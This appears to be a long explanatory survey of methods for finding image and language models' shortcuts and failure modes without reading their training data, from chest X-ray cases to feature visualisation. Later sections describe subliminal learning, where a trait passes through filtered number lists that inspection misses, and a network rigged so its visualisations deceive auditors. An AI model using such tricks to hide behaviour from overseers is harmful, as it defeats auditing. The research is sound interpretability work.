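# Finding a model's failure modes and spurious correlations without manually inspecting its training data

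## What is being looked for, and what counts as not inspecting the data

Machine-learning models learn patterns from examples, and some of those patterns are accidents of how people collected the examples. A model that depends on such an accident can have high average accuracy and still fail on whole groups of inputs. People can look for these flaws by reading through the training examples. Researchers have also built methods for finding them in the finished model, using little or none of its training data. Whether these methods can replace inspecting the data depends on what one hopes to find and on what "without the data" means, which varies considerably between methods.

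### A pneumonia classifier and its hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. They trained a neural network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and measured its AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and NIH, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

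The high figure also looks odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Mixing the hospitals made the task easier, because any feature that identifies the hospital also helps predict pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, yields 0.861.

The evidence that this comes from a metal token technicians place in the corner of the image is less direct than retellings often suggest. The heat maps that highlight the token came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, and which was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Even that network could do without the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The evidence linking hospital recognition to the pneumonia scores comes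 from a further experiment, in which the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network trained on those patients did about as well at Indiana (0.732) as on its own hospitals (0.739). When pneumonia was at 9.9% in Mount Sinai's half and 0.1% in the NIH half, the network reached 0.899 on its own hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana.

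Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to make its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A unit is one of the network's small computing elements, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. The logit of a class is the network's raw score for that class, before conversion into a probability. A test set consists of labelled examples that developers hold back from training to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs.

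### Correlation, reliance, shortcut, failure

A spurious correlation is a pattern in data where a cue and a label occur together although the cue has no meaningful connection to the task. A model relies on a cue if adding or removing it changes the model's output. A shortcut is a spurious cue that a trained model relies on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes correlations in the data from a model's reliance on them, and it separates two origins of the correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than landbirds. Others come from how people collected the data, such as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature.

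A model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. When the first sentence has "always" or "every" and the second has "never" or "no", the odds of the label "contradiction" are ten times higher than elsewhere. Yet when they tested two language models trained on this dataset, BERT and RoBERTa, neither relied on this cue. Three weaker cues for contradiction affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. Someone who read every training example could have found all four patterns without learning which model used which, and this is the best reason to examine the model itself.

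A model can rely on a spurious correlation without making errors that anyone notices. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their location instead of their shape.

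The usual test set could not have shown this. Developers normally split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so any accidental pattern in one also appears in the other. Suppose 95 of every 100 cows in a collection stand on grass and 95 of every 100 camels stand on sand. A rule that uses only the background is then right 95% of the time on both the training and test sets, but gets every cow on sand wrong. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in the star and moon case, at least three rules (go by shape, count the white pixels, go by location) fit the training and test images equally well, so only images that break the pattern can distinguish them.

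In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung commonly treated with a drain through the chest wall. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is dangerous, formed a failure mode, which is a describable group of inputs on which a model errs much more often than on average.

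*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the drain problem in a newer model, MedCLIP, which learned from medical images and text. The difference in AUC was small (0.840 with drains, 0.812 without). The paper's case rests more on the model's later layers, where confidence was higher on images with drains. This suggests that the model relies on drains but does not test it directly.

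Shortcuts can also cause performance gaps that seem to have another cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known performance difference between male and female patients in pneumothorax detection. The difference was significant on a test set with the natural distribution of chest drains but not when both sexes had drains equally often, so much of what looked like a failure on one sex came from the drains.

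Other failure modes don't involve a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked at a hip-fracture detector that caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of femoral neck fractures, which made up an eighth of the cases, and 90.0% of subtle fractures, of which there were only 38. The last figure is rough because it amounts to about four missed patients, though the researchers found the drop statistically significant. Rarity and faint visual signs are enough to explain both drops. Bad labels can also cause failures of this kind. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, a model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, where the original labels had marked only 60% of the affected images as abnormal. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a comparable collapse on particular diagnoses in current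 models that take both images and text, including general-purpose ones. A method that looks only for unwanted cues would miss failures like these.

### Measuring reliance

Testing reliance by intervening is older than computers. Clever Hans, a horse that toured Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst blocked its view of the questioner, and correct answers fell from 50 out of 56 to 2 out of 35. The horse had been watching for small changes in the questioner's posture. Machine-learning papers still use "Clever Hans" as a name for shortcut behaviour.

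Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, put a number on reliance for their experiments with deliberately planted flaws. One of their models estimates bone age from X-rays of the hand, and in its training data a hospital tag appeared on the images of children before puberty. Call the tag $c$ and the class "before puberty" $j$. Take images that have no tag and that the model does not already place in class $j$. Paste the tag into each. The spurious score is the share that switch to $j$:

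$$SC_{c,j} = P\big[\,f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\,\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for image $x$, and $x+c$ is the same image with the tag.

With 100 such images, a model that switches its prediction on 90 scores 0.90, and one that switches on 5 scores 0.05. Adebayo and colleagues treated a score above 0.85 as proof of reliance on the cue. They called a model normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tested. A model that scored 0.40 would fall into neither group, but it would probably still be too unreliable for hospital use.

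The image must start outside class $j$, because otherwise images that the model places in class $j$ with or without the tag would count as hits. Adding 20 such images would raise the harmless model's rate from 5 out of 100 to 25 out of 120, or 0.21, and the model would no longer pass as normal.

The score measures the effect of adding a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used a language model to remove the cue from each text while preserving its meaning, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. The two tests can disagree. Adding a tag to an image may change a model's prediction to the associated class, while removing the tag from an image of that class may leave the correct prediction unchanged because the image contains other evidence.

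A larger limitation of both tests is that somebody must already suspect the cue. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished model for knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. She could compute the tag's score in minutes, but only if she thought to check it. Most of the methods covered here are meant to suggest which cues to check.

### Who decides that a cue is spurious

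Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, so it cannot be determined from the data or the weights alone. The background is a spurious cue when the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task were to sort the same images by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy the spurious one. Adebayo and colleagues likewise rely on domain expertise to decide which cues are spurious.

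Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used the statistical definition, a correlation without causation. In the others, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80), or was not what a human would rely on (53), with some papers giving several of these reasons.

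Relying on a feature can be a fault on one of the four grounds but not on another. Drains accompany treated pneumothorax in many hospitals, so a model that looks for drains may work well at new hospitals, and then it has no fault on the most common ground. Zech and colleagues noted that models that exploit common medical practice may generalise and still be of little clinical use. A model that looks for drains is of little use to an emergency doctor, who needs the diagnosis before anyone has put in a drain. A tool can therefore show at most that a model relies on drains, and someone who knows the clinic has to judge whether that is a fault.

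### Degrees of doing without the data

Three families of methods come up often. Feature visualisation starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it strongly activates a chosen unit or class logit. Attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to the output. Automated search uses a program to look for groups of inputs on which the model errs, or for cues the model may rely on, often by clustering inputs or asking a language model for suggestions.

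Their developers may describe them as data-independent or data-free, and these words cover quite different situations.

- Weights only. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, present a form of feature visualisation as "removing the need for time-consuming manual inspection of training datasets". The procedure comes close to using the weights alone. It begins with a random image, and the only trace of the data is the mean and standard deviation of the training images, which it uses to scale the pixels. Checking the result took more: to show that the network processes the synthetic images much like natural ones, they compared them with 100 real images from each of 11 classes.
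- Weights and some other images or text. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, claim to eliminate any dependence on external data. Their method steers FLUX, an existing text-to-image model, towards pictures that activate chosen parts of a classifier, with the class names as starting prompts. The user needs no dataset, but FLUX learned from images that other people collected, and a cue that it cannot draw (one hospital's tag, say) would be hard to find this way. Attribution also belongs here, since it needs at least one input to explain.
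- Black-box access only. The investigator sends inputs and reads outputs, and sees neither weights nor activations. The inputs still have to come from somewhere, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that the findings inherit the biases of whoever designed them.
- Training data that a machine reads and people do not. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model 5,000 training examples without their labels and had it propose patterns as small true-or-false programs, which a computer then counted across the data. Nobody had to read the examples, but somebody had to possess them.

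The last case is easy to confuse with full access to the model. Casper and colleagues use "white-box" for access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train the model further. They class access to training data, source code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise notes that white-box access typically excludes training data. An outside auditor may therefore have all of a model's weights but be unable to run a search like Ravuru and Srivastava's.

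Some methods avoid manual inspection only in part, because people still look at a small set of training examples selected by a program. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), a program picked out features that matter to a network for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People then looked at the five training images per class that most activated each feature, along with heat maps, and judged whether the feature was part of the object. They marked 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, spread over 357 classes.

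## What manual inspection of training data costs, finds and misses

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, roughly 1,300 for each of its 1,000 classes. One person looking at each photograph for five seconds would need about 1,780 hours, which is most of a working year. Tagade and Rumbelow hope to make this work unnecessary with synthesised images, though a determined team could still inspect a dataset of ImageNet's size by hand.

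No team could manually inspect all the data behind newer models. DataComp CommonPool, which Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, consists of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. It is ten thousand times the size of ImageNet, and viewing it at the same pace would take one person about 8,900 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counted 1.02 trillion tokens (here, roughly words and punctuation marks) in RedPajama, an open text collection built to reproduce the training data of the language model LLaMA. If a trillion tokens contain 750 billion words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them would take 50 million hours, or 25,000 person-years. About half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, but even skipping nine-tenths of the text would leave 2,500 person-years of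 reading.

Reading a random sample costs far less, and for common patterns it may be enough. Rare ones are harder. Suppose that a cue appears in 1 of every 3,000 examples. The chance that $n$ random examples all lack it is $(1-1/3000)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/3000)}\approx 8{,}986.$$

A reader needs about 9,000 examples (12.5 hours at five seconds each) for a 95% chance of seeing the cue once. But the reader has no reason to suspect a correlation until the cue has appeared repeatedly with the same label, and a 95% chance of seeing it five times requires about 27,500 examples. Even then, if the task has two equally common labels, five sightings of a harmless cue will all carry the same label one time in sixteen, and a large collection contains thousands of possible cues.

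Sorting the examples by label first makes the search much easier. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues) reports that a bird feeder is visible in 15% of the training images in ImageNet's hummingbird class (about 195 photographs). Someone sampling at random from all of ImageNet would see one of these about every 6,600 images, but 20 random hummingbird photographs have a 96% chance of including at least one. Looking at 20 photographs from every class would take only 28 hours. That would reveal the correlation, but not whether a given classifier relies on it.

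### Data that inspectors cannot get, or may not want to see

People outside the company that developed a model often have no access to its training data. In 2023 Elazar and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Google had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of the training data for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool, because companies often do not disclose what they train on.

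Public collections such as CommonPool and LAION are lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images again, and some have disappeared by then. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy collected in September 2022 that contained 90.7% of the original image-caption pairs. Someone who inspects a later download may therefore see somewhat different data from what a model was trained on.

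Privacy law may also apply to the inspector. Hong and colleagues explain that the European Union's data protection regulation covers personal information even when it is publicly accessible, and that anyone subject to the regulation needs a legal basis to process such information. The regulation makes some allowance for research, with conditions. Hong and colleagues kept the images from their audit on a secure server and disguised every example they published.

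Some training data is distressing or illegal. LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion image-text pairs, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Its developers removed the links to such material that they had identified and released it again in August 2024. In the text corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined, an automatic classifier marked between 1% and 16.5% of documents as containing toxic language. Inspecting a full corpus by hand could expose reviewers to millions of such documents.

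### What audits have found

In most large audits, a program searches the data and people check a small part of its output. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. The researchers obtained a prediction for each example from a model that had not trained on it, and flagged the examples whose given label looked much less probable than an alternative. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest collections. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with its given label.

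In ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images (11%) for people to check, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.8% of the set. Across the ten collections, the error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to an estimated 10% for QuickDraw's sketches. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples that the program didn't flag. An "error" does not always mean that a better label exists. The workers agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. For the others, they saw both objects or neither, or could not agree.

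Wrong labels in a test set can mislead people looking for failure modes, because they can make correct answers look like mistakes and hide real mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks tended to reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, which raised their accuracy on the original labels and lowered it on the corrected ones.

For text, Elazar and colleagues built a tool that counts and searches, and used it to run sixteen analyses on ten corpora. The tool needs the complete corpus, but no one has to read through it. They searched for the contents of 82 standard test sets and found every test example from one of them, COPA, in RedPajama, so a model trained on that corpus could do well on COPA from memory. Most of the 82 test sets did not appear. They also searched for patterns that looked like personal details and checked 100 random hits of each kind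 by hand. In the web corpus C4, 99 of the 100 supposed email addresses were real, compared with only 7 of the 100 supposed phone numbers in the captions of LAION-2B-en.

Hong and colleagues relied more heavily on human checking, which they give as one reason their audit covered millions of examples instead of billions. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, 0.1% of the whole. Programs extracted the text in the images and flagged possible personal information, and the researchers inspected what was flagged. Much of it was false alarms, but they also found credit card and passport numbers. From this sample, they estimate that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million images of real faces that the automatic blurring missed.

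None of these three audits looked for cues that correlate with a label. Girrbach and colleagues did something close to that across all of LAION-400M, a web-scale collection. A detector marked the people in its images. Three existing models that take both images and text then labelled the perceived gender of 3 million of these people. The researchers trained a faster classifier on 100,000 of these cases, most of which had the same label from all three models, and used it for the rest. They labelled perceived race or ethnicity in a similar way. This produced labels for about 200 million people, and human annotators checked a sample of 648 images. On race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.638 against 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so its race and ethnicity labels are about as subjective as human ones.

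Once the images are labelled, researchers can find correlations by counting. Among images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, the share showing men was 57% higher than in the collection overall. The share showing people the classifier labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share showing people it labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times the usual share. Someone reading captions could have suspected such a pattern but could not have measured it. The researchers still had to choose gender, race and crime words before counting, so they would have missed a correlation involving some other attribute.

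### Letting the model choose the images

Several groups have used a network's internal features to pick a few training images per class for people to inspect, as in *Spuriosity Rankings*. The groups select these features in different ways, which affects what people see.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, by Singla, Nushi and colleagues, presents Barlow, a tool that starts from the model's errors. Barlow uses features from a robust network, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people can more easily recognise what such features respond to. For each class, it picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model under study errs, then builds a small decision tree that splits the images into groups with higher and lower error rates. For the feature used in a split, a person sees the six images that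 activate it most, along with heat maps and copies altered to exaggerate the feature.

For example, a standard network misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's purses, but 41.8% of those that scored low on a feature that appears to detect buckles. This group contained 64% of all the errors on purses. A buckle is part of a purse, so the failure mode here is that the model depends too much on one legitimate feature. For monasteries the feature was greenery, and the error rate rose by 25 percentage points without it. In three of the four settings tried on this network, Barlow found a substantial group of this kind for about 60% of the classes or more. The researchers counted a group as substantial if its error rate was more than 10 points above the average for the class and it contained more than a fifth of the class's errors.

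To test whether people understand the pictures, Singla and colleagues showed online workers 1,200 features, ten for each of 120 groups of images, and nearly always had five people judge each feature. That comes to 60 images and about 50 judgements per group. On average, the workers found more than 800 of the features fairly easy to describe. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft also examined two groups each. Ten could describe the features in both groups, and four could do so in only one.

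Barlow can miss a shortcut that gets nearly every image of a class right, because it leaves few errors to explain, as Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Salient ImageNet*. They instead rank features by their average contribution to the class's logit, which is the feature's average activation times its weight. For each of 232 classes, workers saw the five highest-ranked features, each with its five most activating images, and judged whether the feature belonged to the object. Five workers judged each feature, so a class required 25 judgements and 25 images, under 2% of its training set. The majority called 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, in 93 classes.

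Five images are a small basis for a claim about a class, so Singla and Feizi tested whether the workers' judgements held for more images. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and showed workers the top five and the bottom five. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers saw the same attribute in both groups. Singla and Feizi also added noise to parts of the images to test how much a model relied on each feature. On male ducks, a standard network's accuracy of 95.4% fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise covered a spurious feature such as the water, and by at most 4.6 points when it covered a feature of the bird.

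Ranking by average contribution has a weakness of its own. A feature that adds 6 to the logit on 15% of a class's images and nothing on the rest averages 0.9, so it ranks below a feature that adds 1 to every image. Hummingbird feeders could go unnoticed in this way, and earlier annotators who looked at the top five features had in fact missed them. Neuhaus and colleagues look for variation instead. They multiply each activation by its weight for the class, and apply principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, to the results for all training images of that class. The logit of class $k$ for an image $x$ then splits into a constant and one contribution from each component:

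$$f_k(x)=c_k+\sum_{l}\alpha_l(x)$$

Images with a feeder tend to have a high $\alpha_l$ for some component $l$. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the researchers started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten components whose synthesised images the network most confidently assigned to the class. For each of these, a person looked at the synthesised image and five training images, all with heat maps. A component counted as spurious only if the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the class, all five training images contained that same feature, and the heat maps centred on it.

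The inspection took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. One machine-learning researcher marked 337 components, and a second person's check reduced these to 322, in 230 classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* had reported about twice as many, using a looser definition that did not require the cue alone to trigger the class. Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Four networks all classified pictures of graffiti without a train as freight cars, and pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

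In this procedure, people looked at 50 training photographs per class, about 4% of the total. We can't tell from these projects how many shortcuts remain among the rest. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, which suggests there are more further down the ranking. They also warn that their method may miss cues with no particular place in the image, such as a person's gender or race. All three groups used ImageNet's training images to select what people saw, so an auditor with only a network's weights could not repeat their work in the same way.

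### Cues that people overlook and correlations that models ignore

Choosing better examples to inspect does not help with cues that people cannot see. Singla and colleagues note that networks can use visual attributes very different from the ones people focus on. The traces of the hospital throughout Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays are an example. In text, Elazar and colleagues found that nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile, a widely used corpus, are exactly 8,194 characters long. These documents come from a set of mathematics exercises that someone had cut to that length. A program that counts characters finds this pattern at once, though no reader would notice it.

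The opposite error is to assume that a model uses a correlation because it appears in the data. Girrbach and colleagues compared gender associations in LAION-400M with those in models trained on it or on similar data. For more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they measured how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They then measured how much more closely CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated the word with pictures of one gender than the other. The associations in the data accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's, depending on the photographs used to test it, and for about 64% in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The data are therefore a good first guide to a model's gender associations, but they leave roughly a third of the variation unexplained, and for some words the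 model favoured the opposite gender to the one favoured in the data.

Like BERT and RoBERTa, image classifiers trained on the same examples can differ in how far they rely on a cue. For each of 100 shortcuts, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that show the cue without the object. They then measured how well networks separated these photographs from images that do contain the object. A score of 1 is perfect, and lower scores mean more reliance on the cue. Of two networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 and VOLO-D5 scored 0.882. Part of the gap may come from the choice of photographs, because a smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four networks that helped select them.

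### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, a case in which reading every training example seems to reveal nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before this training.

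Cloud and colleagues also failed to find the trait in the data, using methods that included asking other language models to judge the lists. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose that the instruction slightly shifts the teacher's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, unrelated to the meaning of "cat". A student with the same connections can pick up the trait from this shift. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the signal depended on meaningful associations.

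The explanation fits the known limits of the effect. The teacher and student must start from the same weights to share the accidental connections. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing text data.

Nief and colleagues found further conditions. Their students learned through LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them:

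$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested without one. The untrained model named them in 8.9%.

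Nief and colleagues conclude from this that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI does not say what training method the service uses. The two 2026 papers also disagree about Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe's student models named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned their training settings for each model, which might explain the difference. They also used LoRA, so their result does not show that the effect occurs with full training.

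Subliminal learning is a reason to distrust inspection when developers train a model on text from a close relative of the same model, as they may do when they generate training data automatically. It is not a reason to distrust inspection of ordinary photographs and human writing. When it is a concern, examining the model itself works better than inspecting the data. Hadley and Gultepe report that other researchers recovered the hidden trait by comparing a student's activations before and after training. In their own experiments, they could detect a trace even before training by computing how the number lists would change the original model's weights. This worked for teachers whose activations they had altered directly, but they do not report the same success for teachers that had received a written instruction.

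## Case studies: images synthesised from a model's weights

People who want to examine an image classifier without its data often start with feature visualisation, which turns the network's weights into a picture. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and the standard version comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. The procedure starts with an image of random noise. A program feeds it to the network and reads the logit of a chosen class, or the activation of a chosen unit. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the logit would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. The program moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the logit, and repeats this several hundred times. The weights stay fixed, and only the image changes:

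$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x\big[f_k(x_t)-\lambda R(x_t)\big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $\eta$ is the step size, $R$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty.

Without the penalty, the result is usually speckle that produces a high logit but that a person can't interpret. A typical input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and many tiny changes to them can together raise the logit a great deal. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 changes three times, while 0, 0, 1, 1 is equally bright and changes only once, so the penalty favours the second. Another remedy is to shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes keep raising the logit. However, the more strongly a method favours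 natural-looking images, the more of the image comes from that preference rather than from the network.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave an early example of a possible shortcut in *Inceptionism*. Their synthesised images of dumbbells included a muscular arm. They guessed from the images alone that the training data might not have contained any dumbbells without an arm holding them. Finding out whether the network relies on the arm would require testing it on photographs of dumbbells without one.

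A synthesised image can also leave out some of what a network uses to recognise a class. The procedure produces one high-scoring image, but quite different images may also score highly for the same class. Olah and colleagues warn that a synthesised image may show only one "facet" of what a feature represents, and they consider the diversity of real examples a big advantage. If a network recognises a disease both by a shadow on the lung and by a hospital's tag, the synthesised image might contain only the shadow.

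### The baseball and the shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used feature visualisation to map a whole layer of a network. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the 2014 classifier InceptionV1 and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each, which gave them a million lists of several hundred numbers. A program arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average. They also estimated which class each average supported most.

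The pictures in an atlas are therefore synthetic, but what they depict comes from real photographs. Carter and colleagues point out that an atlas can show only activations that occur in the sample. If the network reacted to a particular sticker but none of the million photographs contained it, the atlas would not show that reaction. The researchers found that 100,000 activations were often enough, but the photographs have to resemble the data one wants to know about.

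An atlas can also cover a single class. The one for "great white shark" contained the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looked like a baseball. The researchers concluded that one detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

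They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about 40% of images, or about 50% when the researchers picked the best corner and size. A rate of 0.4 would fall between the two thresholds for Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score, so these cues clearly affect the network but don't fully determine its answers.

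Carter (2019) announced the work on Google's research blog and called the baseball a sign of a shortcut. Unlike the shortcuts described so far, this one could arise even if baseballs never appeared with sharks in the training data, because the network uses one detector for two things that look alike. Someone could study every shark photograph in ImageNet without suspecting it, which makes this one of the better arguments for looking inside the model. The failure hardly matters in practice, though, because whales and baseballs rarely appear together.

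The atlas also suggested that noodles help the network tell a wok from a frying pan. Carter and colleagues suspect that ImageNet has more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with them. Adding noodles to a frying pan had a weaker effect than adding the baseball had. Carter and colleagues note that some comparisons between classes don't reveal such patches, and that they tested only one network.

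### Do synthesised images take the same path as photographs?

A synthesised image is useful for finding failures only if it shows something about how the network handles real inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated that the image can be completely unrelated to that behaviour. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthesised images with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier's output determines which of two existing units a new unit imitates. The new unit responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, but to doughnuts while someone is synthesising an image for it, so visualising the "feather" unit produces a doughnut. Scrambling the visualisations of the entire last layer in this way reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

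A company could in principle use this trick to hide something from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that will become realistic. The trick works because photographs and synthesised images take different paths through the altered network, so the researchers checked whether the paths also differ in an unaltered one.

Their test compares activations one layer at a time. For two inputs, it ranks the layer's units by activation and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ the average between photographs of a class and a visualisation of that class. The path similarity is

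$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A visualisation of "cat" is scored at each layer by how closely the activations it produces resemble those produced by cat photographs. It scores 1 if the resemblance is as close as that between two cat photographs, and 0 if it is no closer than that between a picture of an aeroplane and a cat photograph. In InceptionV1, ordinary visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

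Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference is to be expected in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. A visualisation must pass this test to be trustworthy, though passing is not sufficient. They also prove that, for most kinds of function, no method of this type can guarantee correct predictions about new inputs. They recommend visualisation for exploring a network but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis.

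### Prototype generation

Tagade and Rumbelow designed prototype generation to pass this test. Their program starts with a random image and first adjusts it until the network gives all classes roughly equal logits, so that the image does not favour any class at the outset. It then runs 512 steps to reduce a combined loss:

$$L = L_c + L_{hf}, \qquad L_c = -f_c(x)$$

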